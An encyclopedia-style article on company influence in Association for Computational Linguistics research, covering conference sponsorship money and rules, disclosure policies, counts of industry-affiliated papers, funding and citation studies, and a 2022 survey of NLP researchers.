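# Big Tech and industry influence in Association for Computational Linguistics research

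## The ACL, its company sponsors and its conflict-of-interest rules

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language, including large language models. Much of the field's research appears at ACL conferences and in its journals. Technology companies are involved in much of this research through papers written by their employees, grants to universities, and models that researchers often test. They also help pay for the conferences. Researchers disagree about how much this involvement affects the questions they study or the results they report, and the disagreement matters more now that the same companies sell the systems NLP researchers examine.

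The society's annual meeting, held in summer, is also called ACL. Its regional chapters for Europe (EACL), North America (NAACL) and the Asia-Pacific region (AACL) hold their own conferences. One of the society's special interest groups runs the other big event, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). In 2025 the annual meeting drew 6,329 people and EMNLP 6,239, according to ACL's *The 2026 Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025), a booklet for prospective sponsors. Papers from all these conferences, their workshops and the society's two journals go into the ACL Anthology, a free archive open to anyone.

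Authors first submit an anonymous manuscript to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that the conferences share, where volunteers review it and an area chair summarises their reviews. Authors who think their paper has a good chance then commit it to a particular conference, where senior area chairs make recommendations and the programme chairs decide. According to the front matter of the 2026 proceedings, ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), that year's meeting received 12,148 submissions. Of these, 2,296 were accepted to the main conference and another 2,163 to Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that miss the main programme. Because reviewers are scarce, ACL Rolling Review adopted a cap on submissions from October 2026.

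Companies are tied to ACL research in several ways. The most visible is authorship, and a paper counts as industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a company affiliation. Companies can also give grants to university laboratories, and a paper counts as industry-funded if its authors acknowledge company money, whoever they work for. Internships bring doctoral students into company laboratories, and some researchers hold company and university posts at once. Companies also release pre-trained models, datasets and software that other people adapt or test, so a paper can depend on a company even if it has no company authors or funding. Conference sponsorship is probably the weakest tie, since the money goes to the organisers and not to the author of any particular paper, but it is the one for which the ACL itself keeps accounts.

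Company staff help to run the society, too. None of the fifteen people on the ACL's executive committee for 2026 lists a technology company as an employer, but six of the eighteen other officers do, at Microsoft, Meta, Duolingo and Dataminr. At the 2026 annual meeting all four programme chairs came from universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two ethics chairs came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Meta. (Most people on these lists give a single affiliation, so some joint posts may be missing.)

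### What sponsors buy

The ACL offered five levels of sponsorship for its 2026 annual meeting, from $7,500 to $50,000. ACL's *The 2022 Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2022) listed the top level, Diamond, at $30,000, and ACL's *The 2025 Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics* listed it at $40,000. The price of the cheapest level rose proportionally more, to two and a half times its 2022 price.

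| Level | 2022 price | 2025 price | 2026 price | Free registrations, 2026 | Exhibition space, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | 7 | Double-width booth |
| Platinum | $20,000 | $27,500 | $35,000 | 5 | Single booth |
| Gold | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | 3 | $10,000 extra |
| Silver | $6,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | 2 | $10,000 extra |
| Bronze | $3,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 | 1 | $10,000 extra |

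Every sponsor also gets its logo and a link on the conference website. Packages from Gold upwards include a list of attendees who want to hear about jobs. Recruitment is plainly a large part of the appeal, and so is publicity. The *Sponsorship Chair Handbook* tells organisers to go back to companies about six months before a conference and stress "the advertising potential". A Diamond sponsor could pay another $5,000 to put its name on the best paper awards, though not to help choose the winners, and a Diamond or Platinum sponsor could brand the social event for $25,000.

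In 2026 sponsors' employees could also register early, a small benefit not listed in the booklet. The San Diego venue could hold 3,500 people a day, and more than 5,000 had attended in person in Vienna the year before. The organisers expected the meeting to sell out, so ACL (2026) opened registration in phases. One presenting author per paper and employees of sponsoring companies could register from 21 April. A paper's other authors, tutorial presenters and everybody else had to wait until 12 May.

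### How much money this is

ACL's *Sponsors* (2025) lists ten Diamond sponsors for that year's annual meeting: Citadel, Apple, Bloomberg, Xiaomi, LinkedIn, Ant Group, Google, Cohere, Alibaba and Meta. On 10 June 2026, about three weeks before the San Diego meeting, the sponsor page listed three: Bloomberg, Capital One and Alibaba Cloud. Apple and Meta had moved down to Platinum. Google, Amazon, IBM, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, all Diamond or Platinum sponsors a year earlier, were not on the page.

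Probably few sponsors joined after that date, since the registration notice already listed fifteen of the sixteen names. The July proceedings also list sponsors under "Academic Ally", a $5,000 category that subsidises researchers' attendance. The June page had no names in the equivalent category. Prices had gone up and the venue was smaller. Either change could have deterred companies, but a list of names can't show which did.

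At full price, the packages on the June list total $429,500: three Diamond ($150,000), six Platinum ($210,000), one Gold ($20,000), one Silver ($12,000) and five Bronze ($37,500). Companies that sponsor two or more conferences get 15% off, so the total would fall to about $365,000 if every sponsor qualified, though any extras would raise it. Calculated the same way, the 2025 list comes to nearly $780,000, so sponsorship income looks much lower in 2026 despite higher prices.

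List prices seem to be a fairly reliable guide to what sponsors commit. Chris Callison-Burch, a University of Pennsylvania professor who was the society's sponsorship director from 2021 to 2025, reported the actual commitments. In *2024Q1 Reports*, Callison-Burch (2024) put them at $382,000 for the 2022 annual meeting and $557,600 for the 2023 meeting. In *2025Q1 Reports*, Callison-Burch (2025) gave $558,866 for the 2024 meeting, out of $1,165,511 for all four of that year's conferences. Pricing the 2024 meeting's sponsors at the 2025 rates, which were mostly unchanged from the year before, gives $568,000, within 2% of the actual figure. List prices therefore suggest that sponsorship of the 2026 meeting had fallen back towards its 2022 level.

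ACL's treasurer wrote in the society's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024) that sponsorship had covered more than 28% of conference expenses in the past year, but gave no total for conference income or spending. If the 28% corresponds to the $1,096,340 that companies committed to the main 2023 conferences, those conferences cost around $3.9 million. Including the $159,877 in sponsorship for workshops and co-located events that year raises the estimate to about $4.5 million. The treasurer's percentage and the sponsorship figures may not cover the same twelve months, so these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

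Sponsorship covers more than a quarter of the ACL's expenses, so the society does depend on companies as a group. The treasurer credited sponsors with making possible its support for students and its diversity programme. Without the money, the society would have to cut such spending, raise fees or draw on its reserves ($5.8 million in mid-2023). One Diamond package gives a single company little leverage, because even at the 2026 price it is little more than 1% of the $4 million in expenses.

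The journals and the Anthology depend less directly on sponsors' money than the conferences do. According to the ACL treasurer, membership fees supplied 97% of the income for the society's core services, including the Anthology, between 2018 and 2023. Sponsorship still affects this income indirectly, because sponsors help to keep the conferences going and everyone who attends a conference has to be a member.

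The sponsor lists are also a poor guide to which companies' products the field studies. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most widely studied language models, but neither appears among the annual meeting's sponsors in 2023, 2024 or 2025, or on the June 2026 page. Callison-Burch recorded in early 2024 that both had been approached. Several of the listed companies, such as Citadel, Capital One and NatWest, are financial firms that mainly want to hire.

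### What sponsors may not decide

The ACL has a written policy on sponsors' conflicts of interest, adopted from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a computer science conference on the social effects of algorithms. The policy gives sponsors no say in which papers or tutorials an ACL conference accepts, whom it invites to speak, who sits on its programme committees or who wins best paper. The ACL promises to acknowledge its funders and to disclose what they get in return. Sponsors pay into a general fund and cannot direct how the organisers spend it.

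That last rule has two exceptions. A company may give money to a specific workshop or to a focus area named in the sponsorship booklet, such as diversity and inclusion. The policy therefore allows a company that wants more research on, say, machine translation to pay for a workshop on it, and doesn't require the society to find equal money for a workshop on a subject that no company cares about. Workshops and co-located events brought in only about 13% of all sponsorship commitments in 2023.

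The ACL has slightly loosened its stance on sponsors' access to participants. Sponsors can ask for a list of the names, email addresses, affiliations and countries of participants who agree to be on it, but may not use it for advertising. The policy on the ACL's administrative site still asks sponsors not to use these lists to invite "subsets of attendees to exclusive parties or events". The 2022 ACL booklet repeated that request. The 2025 and 2026 booklets omit it, and both offer Diamond sponsors help planning private dinners.

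According to Callison-Burch's reports, the society had no standard sponsorship contract as of early 2025, so companies that needed one drafted it themselves. Callison-Burch wanted to change this. A year earlier, the writing-software company Grammarly had asked for a clause that would let it withdraw its sponsorship if Russian individuals had papers in the conference. Callison-Burch passed the request to the society's president, Emily Bender. The next year's report does not include the answer, but it lists Grammarly as a Platinum sponsor of NAACL 2024. The policy prevents sponsors from choosing papers but does not address threats to withdraw sponsorship because of them.

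The society's records show who pays, roughly how much, and under what rules, but not whether the money changes the programme. Anonymous manuscripts make favouritism harder at the reviewing stage, which is some reason to doubt that sponsors' papers are treated more leniently. Testing this would require comparing acceptance rates for sponsors' papers with those for similar papers from elsewhere. The public data do not allow that comparison, because ACL Rolling Review releases review scores and acceptance decisions, with authors' consent, but without names or titles. It would be even harder to detect whether organisers gradually come to favour topics that please sponsors, since the accounts would not record it.

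A conference could avoid the problem by refusing company money. FAccT (2023) set up a committee to consider the implications of taking sponsorship only from foundations. That would be difficult for the ACL. According to the ACL handbook, a foundation grant takes about a year to arrange, and many funders will not support the same conference twice.

### What reviewers and authors have to disclose

A separate ACL policy, last updated in July 2026, covers conflicts of interest in reviewing. People have a conflict with a paper if they co-wrote it or work at the same company or institution as one of its authors. They also have a conflict if, in the previous five years, they were an author's student or supervisor, or wrote or collaborated with an author. The policy also counts "any other circumstances that could cause a bias". People with a conflict may not review the paper or take part in the decision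 on it, and the organisers must hide the reviewers' names from them. Programme chairs may submit to their own conference only if an independent chair handles the paper, and the paper cannot win an award.

These rules are sensible protections against favouring friends and colleagues, but they hardly address funding. They bar a Google employee from reviewing a Google paper, but allow a professor whose laboratory runs on a Google grant to review it if the professor has not recently worked with the authors, unless somebody decides that the final clause applies.

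What authors must tell their readers is a different matter again. In February 2025 Bosten and Kleinberg, who had counted company ties in NLP papers, reported that ACL venues required no conflict-of-interest statement from authors. Strictly speaking, that is no longer the position. Under the current rules, which Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, set out, authors "must confidentially disclose all relevant affiliations and relationships" that may amount to a conflict when they submit. (The society first approved the policy in June 2024 and revised it three times in 2025, so the clause may or may not be older than Bosten and Kleinberg's report.)

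Authors make this disclosure "confidentially", to the organisers. For the meaning of a conflict, Cahill and colleagues refer authors to the reviewing policy, which lists colleagues and co-authors. The rule helps the organisers keep a paper away from the wrong reviewer, but it doesn't help readers of the published paper find out who funded it, so Bosten and Kleinberg's complaint still stands on that point. Authors may name their funders in the acknowledgements, and many do, but the policy doesn't require them to.

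Authors fill in the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, a set of questions about how they did the work, and since EMNLP 2025 the conferences have published the completed checklist with each paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) lists data collection, the limits of datasets, training and evaluation, potential impacts and computing costs among the areas covered, but does not mention funding.

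The same ethics policy creates one firm duty towards companies. Since 25 April 2025, authors who find a new technique for making a model misbehave must try to warn its developer at least 30 days before publishing anywhere, and must document the attempt. This gives the developer time to fix the problem but no power to block publication. The rule does not cover harmful behaviour that a model shows without any special technique, so a researcher who finds that a commercial chatbot gives dangerous advice in ordinary use can publish at once.

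FAccT, whose sponsorship rules the ACL copied, asks authors to disclose much more than the ACL does. Its form, *Option 2. Detailed Funding Disclosure*, introduced in 2022, covers the 36 months before submission and asks for grants, contracts and employment from private, non-profit and public bodies. It also asks for royalties, patent applications, consulting and speaking fees, and payment for expert testimony. The form says that authors who are in doubt about a relationship should list it, and that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias". The conference's executive committee followed the same instructions in April 2022, when its members published their own ties for the previous three years. FAccT (2022) includes a statement from all of them that no employer or funder had ever instructed them on a committee decision.

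A professor who earned consulting fees from a company two years ago and now publishes a favourable evaluation of its model would have to disclose the fees on the FAccT form. At an ACL conference, the professor would at most mention them to the organisers in confidence, and the paper could list a university affiliation without mentioning the fees.

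## Counting company authors in NLP papers

ACL papers often don't show who paid for the research, but they do list authors' affiliations, so these are the easiest company tie to count. Two groups have counted them across most of the ACL Anthology. For 2022, one group found authors affiliated with a large technology company on 14% of papers, and the other found authors affiliated with any company on 36%. Much of the gap comes from differences in their methods, and the higher figure is probably more accurate for the main conferences.

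### Searching for the 100 largest technology companies

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined 78,187 Anthology papers from 1965 to 2022. They took affiliations and acknowledgements from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a collection of more than 110 million research papers, and linked each paper to its Anthology record to find where it had appeared. They then searched the affiliations for the names of universities and of the 100 largest listed technology companies by market value, which they used to represent Big Tech. A paper counted as industry-affiliated if at least one author listed one of these companies.

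Company names change, and text extracted from PDFs contains many errors. The search therefore included aliases (for Meta, these were Facebook and FAIR, the company's AI laboratory) and used fuzzy matching, which accepts words that differ from the right one by a letter or two. It found authors from 45 of the 100 companies.

By this measure, the industry-affiliated share of papers rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The abstract's "180% growth" refers to the rise from 5% to 14%, or nine percentage points. The biggest conferences had higher shares. The share rose from 5% in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021 at ACL, and from 3% to about 25% at EMNLP.

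The long-run growth is probably exaggerated, because Abdalla and colleagues searched papers from every year for companies that were large in 2022. AT&T, Xerox and BBN all published NLP research in the 1990s, but they probably weren't on a 2022 list of technology giants. The list also leaves out companies that aren't publicly traded. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI and Hugging Face are missing, and Huawei and ByteDance presumably are too.

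There is also a mistake in how the paper describes the shares of individual companies. It gives Microsoft 12%, IBM 8%, Alphabet 7%, Meta and Amazon 5% each, and Alibaba and Tencent 3% each. A footnote calls these shares of all papers, which can't be right. All the companies together reached only 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022, so their share of the whole collection must be well below 14%, and Microsoft alone can't have 12%. The figures are probably shares of industry-affiliated papers. (Even that reading is a little odd, since the seven companies add up to 43% at most and leave more than half for 38 smaller ones.)

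Microsoft published on all fifteen of the most common topics, while Salesforce concentrated on dialogue systems and Alphabet on machine translation, topics close to their products. Meta's papers had a median of 8 citations a year, compared with 2.82 for Microsoft and 3.20 for Stanford. But averaged over all companies, the median was 1.77, almost the same as the universities' 1.74, so only a few company laboratories attract unusually many citations.

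### Counting every for-profit company

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted for-profit companies of any size. They downloaded 66,924 papers published at ACL venues since 2000 and kept 58,687 after removing whole proceedings volumes, papers with missing or garbled affiliations, and some other problem files. A pattern-matching program sorted the affiliations. "Ltd", "GmbH" or a brand name such as OpenAI marked a company, while "University" marked a non-company, a category that also included research institutes and non-profits. The patterns covered 99.62% of affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg refined them by inspecting the results but published no error rate.

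Overall, 27.65% of the papers had at least one company author. The annual share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg treat each of these papers as having a conflict of interest.

About nine in ten industry-affiliated papers also had an author from outside industry. Only 1,574 papers, or 2.68% of the total, had only company authors. In another count of NLP papers, *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026) also found rapid growth in joint work between companies and universities, from no papers in 1979 to 742 in 2021.

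The share also varies a lot by venue. It was 35% at EMNLP, 32% at ACL and 30% at NAACL, but 24% at EACL and 18% at workshops. It was 23% in *Computational Linguistics*, the older of the society's two journals, and 32% in the newer one, *Transactions of the ACL*. These figures pool all the years, and about 80% of the EMNLP papers date from 2019 or later, compared with about 20% of the workshop papers. Some of the difference between EMNLP and workshops is therefore due to the age of the papers.

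### Why the figures for 2022 differ so much

For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from the 829 in the main EMNLP 2022 proceedings and checked the affiliations by hand. Of these, 44 had at least one company author, six had an author from a non-profit organisation but none from a company, and the remaining 50 had only academic or government authors. The 95% confidence interval for the share with a company author is roughly 34% to 54%.

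Aitken and colleagues compare their 44% with the automatic count's 24% for EMNLP in 2019–2021 and take the difference as confirmation that the share is growing. It may well be growing, but a person reading affiliations also catches companies that the automatic search missed or didn't cover, so the size of the increase can't be determined from these two figures.

The most obvious cause of the gap between 14% and 36% is how each study defined a company. Bosten and Kleinberg included start-ups, private firms and businesses outside technology. The absence of OpenAI and similar laboratories from the list of 100 can't explain most of the gap, because the two counts already disagreed before those laboratories published much. Even if every year from 2019 to 2024 had matched the 36% peak, Bosten and Kleinberg's totals would imply company authors on at least 16% of papers from 2000 to 2018. Abdalla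 and colleagues found company authors on only 5% of papers in 2017, near the end of that period.

A count based on a longer list of large companies also gives a share well above 14%. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) studied the limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025, using a language model to check affiliations against the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest listed companies. It doesn't report the size of each group, but its statistical results imply that 641 papers had only large-company authors and 11,355 had none, which means about 29% had at least one. That figure could be somewhat too high, because a single wrongly labelled affiliation can put a paper in the company group, and a human checker agreed with the model on only 90% of 80 affiliations.

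The two big counts also cover different papers. Abdalla and colleagues used the whole Anthology, including conferences such as COLING and LREC that Bosten and Kleinberg left out. In 2019–2021 these had lower company shares than EMNLP, ACL and NAACL. More importantly, Abdalla and colleagues collected their full texts on 30 August 2022, so their 2022 figure must omit that year's EMNLP, which was held in December. EMNLP usually has the highest company share of any conference, and it supplied 1,813 of Bosten and Kleinberg's 5,272 papers for 2022. If 44% of those 1,813 had company authors, leaving out EMNLP would lower Bosten and Kleinberg's 2022 share from 36% to about 32%.

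Bosten and Kleinberg's peak partly reflects which venues their data include. Workshops supplied 1,265 of their 4,043 papers in 2019, but only 17 of 5,133 in 2021 and 189 of 5,272 in 2022. ACL workshops didn't shrink that much in those years, so the program probably missed many of their papers. If each venue's share had stayed at its long-run average, the loss of workshop papers alone would have raised the overall share by three or four percentage points between 2019 and 2022.

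Errors in text matching are harder to measure, and they can make the company share look too high or too low. Abdalla and colleagues report extracting 23,606 author affiliations from their 78,187 papers, fewer than one for every three papers. If papers without a readable affiliation stayed in the total, as they seem to have, the company share is too low. Bosten and Kleinberg removed such papers.

Fuzzy matching, however, can credit a company with papers it had no part in. The search pattern that Abdalla and colleagues print for Meta allows two wrong letters, although they describe the limit as fewer than two. Taken literally, the pattern would accept "data" for "Meta" and the "Main" in Frankfurt am Main for "FAIR", so a university's data science department could count as a Meta laboratory. Their tables also show signs of false matches. Block, a payments company founded in 2009, has a median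 of 5 citations per paper and 0.31 per year, which suggests that the typical "Block" paper appeared around 2006. York University in Toronto has more highly cited work than New York University in the tables, probably because the search for York also matched New York University.

The automatic search seems to miss more companies than it wrongly counts. For a separate study of CVs, Abdalla and colleagues looked up one randomly chosen author for each ACL 2022 paper, and 30% of those authors worked in industry. About 30% or more of ACL papers that year should therefore have had at least one company author, well above the 20% that the automatic search found for 2019–2021.

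| Study | Papers | Companies counted | Industry-affiliated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | Anthology, 2022 | 100 largest listed technology companies | 14% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | EMNLP, 2019–2021 | 100 largest listed technology companies | 24% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | ACL venues, 2022 | Any for-profit company | 36% |
| Aitken and colleagues | 100 main EMNLP papers, 2022 | Any for-profit organisation | 44% |
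| Thaeprasit and colleagues | ACL and EMNLP, 2020–2025 | Forbes Global 2000 | About 29% (inferred) |

Determining exactly how much each cause contributes would require running both methods on the same papers. The share at the main conferences in 2022 was most likely between a third and a half. For the whole Anthology, which includes workshops and smaller conferences, it is probably between 14% and 36%.

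### Recent papers, and papers outside the Anthology

Only the count by Thaeprasit and colleagues reaches 2025, and none covers 2026. That count doesn't give company shares by year, so it can't show whether they are still rising. Bosten and Kleinberg found a slight fall after 2022, which could mean that the share has levelled off, but their mix of venues changed again. EACL, which has a below-average company share, supplied 20 papers in 2022 and 704 in 2024. The earlier growth extended beyond NLP. A 2020 study by Ahmed and Wahed, cited by Abdalla and colleagues, also found company participation rising in 171,000 papers from many computer science conferences.

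The number of papers in the conferences' Industry Track, which is meant for papers about real-world systems, can't replace an affiliation count, because company researchers can also submit to the main programme and academics can submit to the Industry Track. The 2025 annual meeting accepted 108 Industry Track papers, 1,699 main-programme papers and 1,392 Findings papers, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025). If the 29% estimate held for 2025, about 900 of the main-programme and Findings papers had a large-company author.

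Anthology counts also miss a growing part of NLP research. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) identified 63,132 papers on NLP topics from 2010 to 2026. About a quarter appeared outside NLP venues, at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR or at general AI conferences. Among 4,181 established NLP researchers, the average share of papers at general machine learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. The share of newcomers who published most of their first three lead-author NLP papers at machine learning venues rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024.

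Some of the best-known company papers appeared at NeurIPS rather than at ACL venues, including OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT) and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power. Jurgens didn't separate authors by employer, so it isn't clear whether company researchers are leaving ACL venues faster than academics. If they are, companies' role in the field could be growing even if their share of the Anthology stays flat.

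NeurIPS and ICLR are peer-reviewed, like ACL conferences. There is less evidence on whether the leading laboratories now bypass peer review. Abdalla and colleagues point out that ChatGPT came out on a website before any peer review of the science behind it. But *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, found that companies were posting more papers, both alone and with universities. Many of those preprints lacked usable affiliation data, and a preprint may later appear at a conference. None of these studies measures how much research companies publish only on their own websites or do not publish at all.

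### What an affiliation can show

Affiliation counts are most useful for comparing years or venues with one fixed method. Even then, the share of papers with at least one company author will tend to grow because author lists are getting longer. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, the average ACL paper had 3.35 authors in 2018 and 4.94 in 2024. If 25% of papers with 3.35 authors included a company author, and co-authors' employers were unrelated, then about 35% of papers with 4.94 authors would include one, even with the same proportion of company researchers in the field. Co-authors often do share an employer, so the real effect is smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the growth since 2018.

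The rule also treats a paper by ten Google employees the same as one by nine academics and a summer intern. It doesn't show who chose the research question or whether the company could have stopped publication. It also misses company money, so a professor with a Google grant counts as an academic, as does a doctoral student who spent last summer at Meta but lists only a university. For this reason, Aitken and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on industry presence.

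## Company money, internships and reliance on company models

CVs often list company grants and internships that don't appear in affiliations. Abdalla and colleagues began their CV study with 701 authors, one from each paper at the 2022 annual meeting. They removed nine who asked to be left out and eleven who never received the email offering that choice, leaving 681.

Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had at some point received company money for their research. Of the students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship. These shares were much lower in Europe than in the United States and China, especially for faculty.

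| Group | All | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty who had received company funding | 66% | 72% | 69% | 38% |
| Students who had held a company scholarship or internship | 74% | 81% | 75% | 65% |

Alphabet gave 18% of the grants they found, followed by IBM (11%), Microsoft (8%) and Amazon (7%).

The 66% includes any professor who received even one company award, of any size, at any point in their career, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of NLP professors depend on companies. A professor who won a small Google award in 2009 and has relied only on public grants since would count.

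Missing CVs are a bigger problem. Abdalla and colleagues told their annotators to mark professors who listed no grants as "Unknown" rather than "No", since a senior professor has almost certainly won something. That is reasonable, but it means the 66% covers only professors who list their grants. The figure is too high if professors are keener to mention a Google award than a routine public grant, and too low if those with the most company money prefer not to publish a CV. Abdalla and colleagues don't report how many professors were "Unknown". If it was a third of all professors, the true share could be from 44% to 77%.

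The annotators also did not always find the same facts. An extra annotator repeated the search for 20 authors and agreed with the first 85% of the time on whether someone had any company grant, but only 54% of the time on exactly which companies gave them. For internships the figures were 71% and 43%. These percentages are only possible if the comparison covered 13 people for grants and 7 or 14 for internships, so they are very rough. When the annotators disagreed, it was usually because one had missed an entry that the other found. The ranking of grant-givers is therefore less reliable than the 66% figure, and the student figure, which includes internships, is less reliable than the faculty one.

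Abdalla and colleagues suggest that the European figures, 38% for faculty and 65% for students, could indicate that younger researchers are growing more dependent on companies. But the two figures count different things. An internship is a job, and the faculty figure leaves out any internships professors did as students.

### Company funding in acknowledgements

Acknowledgements, unlike CVs, connect money to a particular paper. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used funding records from Scopus, a bibliographic database, for 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, including ACL and EMNLP. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, not only Big Tech companies. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over 2018–2022 as a whole, the share was highest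 in NLP, at 11%.

These figures are a lower bound, since authors can forget or decline to name a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas think the fall after 2020 could mean companies are losing interest in conferences. A fall of two percentage points seems weak evidence for that, particularly since grants to universities are a poor guide to where companies' own staff publish.

The figures of 66% for faculty and 11% for NLP papers can both be right, because a professor may have had one company grant and written fifty papers without it.

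Company funding may be more common in research on large language models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers published between 2022 and 2024 at eight conferences, four of them run by the ACL or its chapters. Of the 998 papers with an identifiable type of funder, 29% had company funding and 85% had government funding. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 16% of papers with any stated funder had company funding. However, Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract the funders, and it found a type for only about one paper in six, so those papers may not be typical.

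### Are company-funded papers cited more?

Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, about twice as many as papers with other funding and more than eight times as many as papers with no stated funder.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 3.5% |
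| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 1.9% |

The difference is large, but it can't show that company money makes papers more influential. Companies can choose to fund laboratories that are already famous, and the comparison pools different years and fields. The last group also probably includes many papers by company employees, who have no reason to acknowledge a grant from their own employer.

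Gnewuch and Ruas also say that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages, in the last column of the table, are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each, so the percentages don't measure the share of papers above a common citation threshold. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

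The ratio also favours small groups. If every paper has ten citations, a group of ten papers and a group of a hundred both have an h-index of 10, so 100% of the smaller group is "high impact" but only 10% of the larger one. The same thing happens with real citation counts, which vary more. If the share of papers with more than *c* citations falls in proportion to 1/*c*², a common approximation, the h-index grows with the cube root of the group's size. The publicly funded group is 5.2 times as large as the company-funded one, so even if both were cited equally often, its ratio would be about 4%, almost exactly what Gnewuch and Ruas found. Only the 2% for unfunded papers is clearly lower than group size can explain.

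Another claim contains a simpler mistake. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the right figure is about 1.8%. (They say the correlation comes from Levene's test, which compares how spread out groups are and doesn't produce a correlation, so even the 1.8% is doubtful.)

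The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity". Company-funded papers cite each other about two percentage points more than average, but for the other two groups, the excess is even larger. The "recency bias" in the title is real but tiny. Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding.

Having a company author seems to matter less for citations than having company funding. Median citations were almost the same for companies and universities, but Abdalla and colleagues found a higher mean for companies (4.09 citations a year) than for universities (2.85), which suggests that companies produce more of the very highly cited papers. Meta's papers averaged 114 citations, but half had 20 or fewer.

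### University papers built on company models

Aitken and colleagues used their sample of 100 EMNLP 2022 papers to measure how far researchers rely on companies' work. For each paper they recorded the pre-trained models and datasets it used and the earlier results it tried to beat. If a model started from another model's weights, they traced that other model too.

Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pre-trained model, including 43 of the 50 with only academic or government authors. Companies had produced nearly all of these models, often with university partners, and cost is an obvious reason. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million to train a model with 11 billion parameters, which was already a modest size. Seven of the papers introduced a new pre-trained model, and five of those had company authors.

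The headline finding is that papers cited industry-affiliated work at least three times as often as expected. Most of the key works from 2022 that the sample cited (models, datasets or earlier results) had a company author, compared with an expected share of 13.3%. But the 13.3% counts only the 100 largest listed technology companies, found by automatic search, whereas Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit company when they classified the cited works.

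By that broader definition, 44% of their sample was industry-affiliated. Three times 44% is more than 100%, so the reported threefold ratio would be impossible with this baseline. The 44% isn't a perfect baseline either, because EMNLP has an unusually high company share and many of the cited works appeared elsewhere. Still, most of the threefold difference probably comes from comparing two different definitions. The finding about models doesn't depend on the baseline and is much stronger evidence of reliance.

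Papers with a company author were less likely to release code or data (75%) than papers with only academic or government authors (94%). When Aitken and colleagues classified papers by the majority of their authors instead, the gap was smaller, with 78% of company-majority papers releasing code or data and 86% of the rest. Their counts imply that six of the 21 papers with some company authors but no company majority released nothing, about the same rate as for company-majority papers (five of 23). One company co-author may be enough to keep code private, though these numbers are small.

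Academic and company papers in the sample claimed new best scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) about equally often, but the company papers reported larger relative gains. In ordinary settings, the average gain was 15.7% for company papers and 7.0% for academic papers. In restricted settings, such as learning from a few examples, the averages were 39.2% and 16.8%.

Relative gains look big when the old score was low. A 2-point gain is 100% on a score of 2 but 2.5% on a score of 80. In absolute terms, the gap between company and academic papers disappears. Academic papers gained 2.8 points on ordinary records and company papers gained 2.0. In restricted settings, academic papers gained 4.5 points and company papers 5.1. Company researchers seem to have worked more often on tasks where earlier scores were poor.

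### What NLP researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It covers 327 people who had co-written at least two ACL publications in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 74% agreed at least weakly that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction. And 82% expected companies to produce the most widely cited papers of the next ten years.

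Most academics (82%) and most company researchers (58%) were worried about company influence. Company researchers made up 22% of the sample. If they had made up 30%, as in the CV study, the overall figure would still be about 75%, so the mix of employers has little effect on it.

Geography could matter more, since 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members were from the United States, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the poll on Twitter, which may have attracted people who enjoy debating such questions. No one appears to have polled ACL authors on the same question since, so these results reflect opinion before chatbots became widely used.

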